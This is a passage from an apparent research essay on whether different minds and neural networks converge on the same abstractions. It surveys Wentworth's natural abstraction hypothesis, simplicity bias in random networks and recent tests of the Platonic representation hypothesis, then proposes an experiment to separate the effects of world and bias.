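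Yet an agent that wants a perfect score in the first game has to treat the two halves differently, however it numbers the squares. The goal makes this distinction necessary, and the choice of machine changes only how long a description the distinction needs. The machine affects the result when the agent has too little memory for the longer description.

### Wentworth's reply

In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth rejects most of the conditions Harwood proposes. He agrees that the environments must be mostly the same, but says that if minds with different goals and constraints failed to converge, this would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. He requires the goals and constraints only to reward fairly general-purpose capabilities, and the minds to acquire them.

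Different senses need not prevent convergence either, though Wentworth expects minds with very different senses to need more capability to converge. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Another commenter pointed out that deafblind people use the same abstractions as everyone else.

Wentworth thinks that an environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, that weaker agents use only some of them, and that weaker agents with similar senses or goals tend to use similar subsets.

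This reply deals fairly well with the pixel game. The board starts in a random state, so the colour of one square carries no information about any other. There are 2^36 possible target patterns, about 69 billion, and an agent that had to be ready for any of them would need to know the colour of all 36 squares. The halves and the rim come from the scoring rules, and the board has no natural latent to share. One commenter made a similar point and added that if both agents played on the same board, each would need the other's categories to predict the other's moves.

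With a gas, by contrast, a mind with unusual goals may still use the usual summary. Suppose it cares only about where one particular molecule will be in a minute. Chaos makes ordinary measurements of the molecules' starting positions useless for this, so the mind can't do better than the temperature, pressure and volume. If it cares about the tenth digit of the molecule's position, even those don't help, so no summary is useful to it. But a mind with much more precise senses could follow the molecule for longer, which would make a different summary worthwhile.

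General capability could reduce this dependence on senses and goals. A capable mind can build a thermal camera if it can't see heat. If it learns its goal late, like a player who finds out how to win only near the end of a game, it does best to gather resources and knowledge that would help with many different goals. Such minds have a reason to learn concepts that their current senses and goals don't require.

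The argument most relevant to machine dependence is Wentworth's claim that a mind could avoid natural abstractions only by using exponentially more computation or data, for instance to simulate everything at the quantum level. Changing the machine would not erase a difference that large. If an abstraction reduces a calculation from 2^1,000 steps to a million, a mind that needs a thousand times as many steps to use it still needs only a billion.

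However, this argument compares natural abstractions with using no abstractions. *Ellipse* and *Epicycle* both take far fewer resources than tracking every atom of the planet, and the argument gives no reason to expect one over the other. It also needs discreteness, the claim that no rival set of summaries is nearly as accurate while using nearly as few resources. Wentworth states this claim without proving it. Eisenstat's random walk suggests that it fails in some environments, because any sufficiently fine choice of times summarizes the walk about equally well.

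The claim that capable minds converge may also be circular. Wentworth says that full generality requires the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions, and if this is part of what "capable" means, then capable minds converge by definition. To make a real prediction, we would have to measure capability without mentioning concepts, for example by a mind's total log loss on a set of tasks chosen beforehand.

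Harwood reports a more quantitative proposal from fellow researcher Alex Altair. Small changes to a mind's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, and large changes in its abstractions might require exponentially different goals. The same could be true of reference machines. The hypothesis could then allow exceptions for very contrived minds without applying only to identical ones, but someone would first have to define the distance between two goals and between two sets of concepts.

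### Convergence as in evolution

The 2026 post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts the conditions that Wentworth resists. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but have similar shapes because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. This shape also depends on having a spine. Squid, which have none, hunt in the same water but look nothing like sharks. The post proposes that minds likewise converge on abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments, and that the result may depend on accidental features of the learner.

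The most universal pressure the post describes is the pressure to save bits. An apple has around 10^25 degrees of freedom at the atomic level, but a few variables such as position and momentum are often enough to predict what it will do. The post therefore predicts that aliens will discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. It predicts that they will share categories such as "container" and "obstacle" if they live at a similar scale to ours, and "money" and "promise" if they study people.

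Its main example of dependence on the learner comes from computer vision. Ordinary image classifiers label photographs of apples as people do. But a change to the pixels that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple a toaster with high confidence, so its concept of an apple matches the human one only on normal images. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on each image at several resolutions at once and required consistent answers across them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For example, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the cloud's white pixels as snow, and the one that turned an elephant into a dinosaur made it green and added spikes.

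On this account, a learner develops human-like visual concepts from internet images only if it has the right constraint. That supports the sceptic, since the first classifiers had the same kind of data and learned different concepts. But the constraint could also come from the environment. An animal that walks towards an elephant sees it at many resolutions and has to recognise it at all of them. A classifier trained only on separate still images doesn't see how the same object looks as it gets closer, so the example may reflect a difference in data as much as a difference in bias.

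Some readers doubted that the new hypothesis is distinct from the old one. One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that the convergent evolution of wings and the physical laws of flight are aspects of the same phenomenon. Another said that the important question is whether minds need to share anything beyond two nearly universal pressures, to predict well and to use resources efficiently. This seems the right question, because the hypothesis covers a wide variety of minds if those pressures are enough, but only closely related ones if minds also need the same architecture.

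A third commenter argued that concepts are clusters of similar things, and that similarity depends on how we measure it. Colours that are close together when we measure red, green and blue can be far apart when we measure hue, saturation and lightness. Another reader replied with an example of dots from two sources, warped so that no clusters are visible. A dot's position carries as much information about its source as it did before the warp, so the two sources could be a concept without being clusters. But the reader identified the sources by looking for the shortest rule that describes the dots, and which rule is shortest depends on the choice of reference machine.

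### The bias of randomly chosen networks

Researchers can measure at least one kind of bias directly. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that take seven bits and return one. A network's behaviour on all 128 possible inputs can be written as a string of 128 output bits, so there are 2^128 possible behaviours. The researchers chose the parameters of a ten-layer network at random a hundred million times and recorded the resulting strings.

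Mingard and colleagues estimated each string's complexity with a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) explains that the measure counts the words the compression algorithm adds to its dictionary as it reads the string, so a repetitive string has low complexity. Mingard and colleagues found that a string's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, much as in the Solomonoff prior.

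The strength of this bias depends on σ_w, which sets how widely the random parameters spread. The number of strings with complexity K grows like 2^K. With σ_w = 1, the bias almost exactly cancelled that growth, so the network was about equally likely to produce any level of complexity. With σ_w = 8, the simplest strings were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average string, but complex strings were so numerous that they made up most of the network's output.

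This made a large difference to learning. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test. Networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors than networks with σ_w = 8 when the target was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

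In another experiment, changing only σ_w greatly changed the bias of networks with the same architecture and the same 100 training inputs. None of the solutions in 10,000 samples with σ_w = 1 had a complexity above about 70, and none in 10,000 samples with σ_w = 8 had a complexity below about 70. But networks with ReLU units, a very common design, kept nearly the same bias when σ_w changed.

The bias seems to come mainly from the network rather than the training method. The 2023 preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* cites evidence from many datasets and architectures that training finds a given function about as often as choosing parameters at random and keeping only the networks that fit the data would.

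Sterkenburg calls the finding interesting and possibly significant. But he doubts that treating this bias as an approximation to "the" universal prior is useful, or even meaningful. The bias matches one type of compression, and we still need to ask which data it suits.

A worked example supports his doubt. The function that returns its first input bit gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones if we list the inputs in the usual order, but a string with no visible pattern if we list them in a random order. Specifying a random order of the 128 inputs takes about 716 bits, more than five times the length of the string. The networks' bias matches Lempel–Ziv complexity in the usual order, so it would not match complexity measured on a machine built around the random order.

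The natural abstraction hypothesis requires only that the minds in question share a bias, not that the bias be universal. Mingard and colleagues report broadly similar behaviour with other training methods, activation functions and measures of complexity. This is decent evidence that a family of artificial networks shares a bias, but little evidence about brains or very different machines. It also concerns only which function a network computes, not how the network represents things internally.

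### Whether separately trained networks have similar representations

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. It is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, and researchers have since tested it in several ways.

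The two most common measures are mutual nearest-neighbour overlap and centered kernel alignment (CKA). Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap finds each item's k closest items in each network and calculates the fraction that appear in both lists. If k is 10 and three neighbours match, the item scores 0.3. CKA compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one network with those in the other.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons larger networks can look more similar than they are. Even unrelated representations get a positive CKA similarity score, which grows with the ratio of the number of dimensions in the representations to the number of items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by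 luck.

To correct for both, they shuffled which image went with which caption, repeated the whole search many times and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. They tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that more capable networks increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

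In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison mixes up two differences. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. So they added a global measure that ignores exact distances. It builds the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model, and counts the links that both models share. This measure also rose with capability after the correction. When they required the distances to match as well, the trend weakened both locally and globally.

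The strictest requirement is very hard to meet. The formula multiplies the credit for a shared link by e^(−|log ratio of the distances|/τ). With τ = 0.01, a link whose two distances differ by 1% gets about 37% of the credit, and one whose distances differ by 10% gets less than a hundredth of a percent. The strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, is a hundred times smaller, so failure at that level is compatible with a good deal of agreement about distances.

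*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most damaging result. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap stayed stable for pairs of models that used the same kind of data. The paper points out that with only 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbours because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with a caption about the same make of car.

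An overlap of 0.008 is still far above the level expected by chance, which is below 0.000001. The overlap also stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, staying at 1% of all items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Better language models and richer captions didn't close this gap. When Koepke and colleagues reran the original test with more recent language models, the upward trend levelled off.

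Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the different standards of agreement from weakest to strongest in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The Platonic hypothesis is a claim of agreement by the strongest standard, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is one of the weakest.

These negative results are stronger evidence against a single shared representation than against natural latents. A photograph shows a car's pose, which a caption usually omits. A latent that is redundant across the two can contain only information found in both, such as the kind of car. The theory therefore predicts broad agreement but allows differences in detail. The result with richer captions is harder to explain this way, because those captions should have had more in common with the photographs.

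Neighbour overlap can also miss a perfect translation, such as the one between the two models of a rectangle. The model that stores width and height puts a 1 × 10 rectangle closer to a 1 × 11 than to a 2 × 5. The model that stores area and ratio puts it closer to the 2 × 5, because those two have equal areas and their ratios differ by only 0.3.

### Shared training data and shared architecture

Even strong agreement wouldn't show that the world caused it, because people designed the networks in these tests and made or selected their training data.

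Willison (2024) quotes an engineer at OpenAI who had trained many generative models and concluded that, with enough parameters and training time, nearly all models trained on the same dataset converge to the same point. On this view, the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour. This would support the claim that shared data overcomes different biases. But if the data are human writing, the models may be converging on human concepts because people have already put those concepts into the data. *an ontology of representations limits of universality* makes this objection and describes what current systems converge on as the human-scale world "filtered through human instruments and theories".

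Other evidence suggests that architecture matters too. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models that read text from left to right with one that reads in both directions. The three resembled one another more than any of them resembled the fourth when similarity was measured by CKA, and architecture predicted similarity better than the data source or the organisation that trained the model. Neighbour overlap, another measure of similarity, did not separate the two groups. With only four models, the effect of architecture is also hard to separate from the effect of the tasks that usually go with it.

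*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) covers networks that predict the results of actions in five simulated control tasks. Those with transformer-based vision systems became more alike during training, while the one with a ResNet, an older design, diverged from them. All of them predicted the same simulated worlds, so the task alone was not enough to make them all converge. However, the vision systems stayed fixed during training, so each network kept its vision system's existing biases.

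In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA, a measure of how similar two networks' representations are, was 0.864 between untrained networks with random parameters but only 0.612 between trained ones. Much of the similarity that people attribute to learning may therefore come from architecture.

Among the trained models, similarity was higher on problems that most failed (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Similarity was also much higher in the layers before a model's answer was settled (0.875) than in later ones (0.274). If capable minds converge because they represent the world correctly, we would expect similarity to be highest where the models succeed.

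These scores may be inflated, because the hard group contained only 201 problems, while language models of this size represent each input with thousands of numbers. Gröger and colleagues showed that this combination inflates CKA, and it may do so for untrained networks too. But the inflation can't easily explain why the scores differ so much between early and late layers of the same models.

Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use the information they share. They trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's representations whether it would answer correctly, then applied the classifier to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the relevant information from a model's representations, only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers changed. So even when a concept can be detected in two networks, it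 may have little effect on the output of either.

### How to separate a shared world from a shared bias

An experiment would have to vary the world and the bias independently to separate their effects. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggested training one learner on the outputs of another and checking whether they generalise the same way. This would measure how similar their biases are, but it couldn't show what the world contributes, because one learner would have learned from the other.

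A better test would use two simulated worlds, each with two cameras. In the first world, both cameras reveal a common quantity, such as the temperature of a gas, and are otherwise independent, so there is a natural latent. In the second, the cameras share just as much information, but no single quantity captures it, as with Shen's point and line. Researchers would then train networks to predict one camera's images from the other's, with no examples shared between networks.

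An experimenter can vary the bias by using networks designed to look for patterns among neighbouring pixels and giving some of them images with the pixels in a different order. The shuffled images contain the same information, but a pattern that was easy to find may now be hard to find. A fixed random order for a 32 by 32 image takes about 8,770 bits to specify, and shuffling only part of the image takes fewer, so the experimenter can adjust how far apart the biases are. The shuffle should stay within each camera's image so that the division into two observables is preserved.

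| World | Biases | If the world produces agreement | If shared bias produces agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latent | Same | Latents match | Latents match |
| Natural latent | Different | Latents match | Latents differ |
| No useful natural latent | Same | Latents differ | Latents match |
| No useful natural latent | Different | Latents differ | Latents differ |

Existing tests mostly resemble the first row, where both explanations predict the same result. Tests like those in the second and third rows could distinguish them. If networks with different biases agree only where there is a natural latent, that would support Wentworth's view. Agreement in a world without a natural latent would have to come from the networks themselves. Both explanations could be partly true, and the size of the effect in each row would then show how much each contributes.

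The comparison is fair only between networks that predict equally well, since a network might lack the latent only because it was badly trained. The experimenter should also try to translate each network's latent into the other's, instead of relying on neighbours or distances, and check that changing the latent changes the network's predictions. Untrained networks would provide a baseline.

If the networks with different biases agreed in the first world, researchers could then make their biases more different until they stopped agreeing. That would give a first measurement of how much learners' biases can differ while the learners still agree about a shared world, at least for learners people know how to build.
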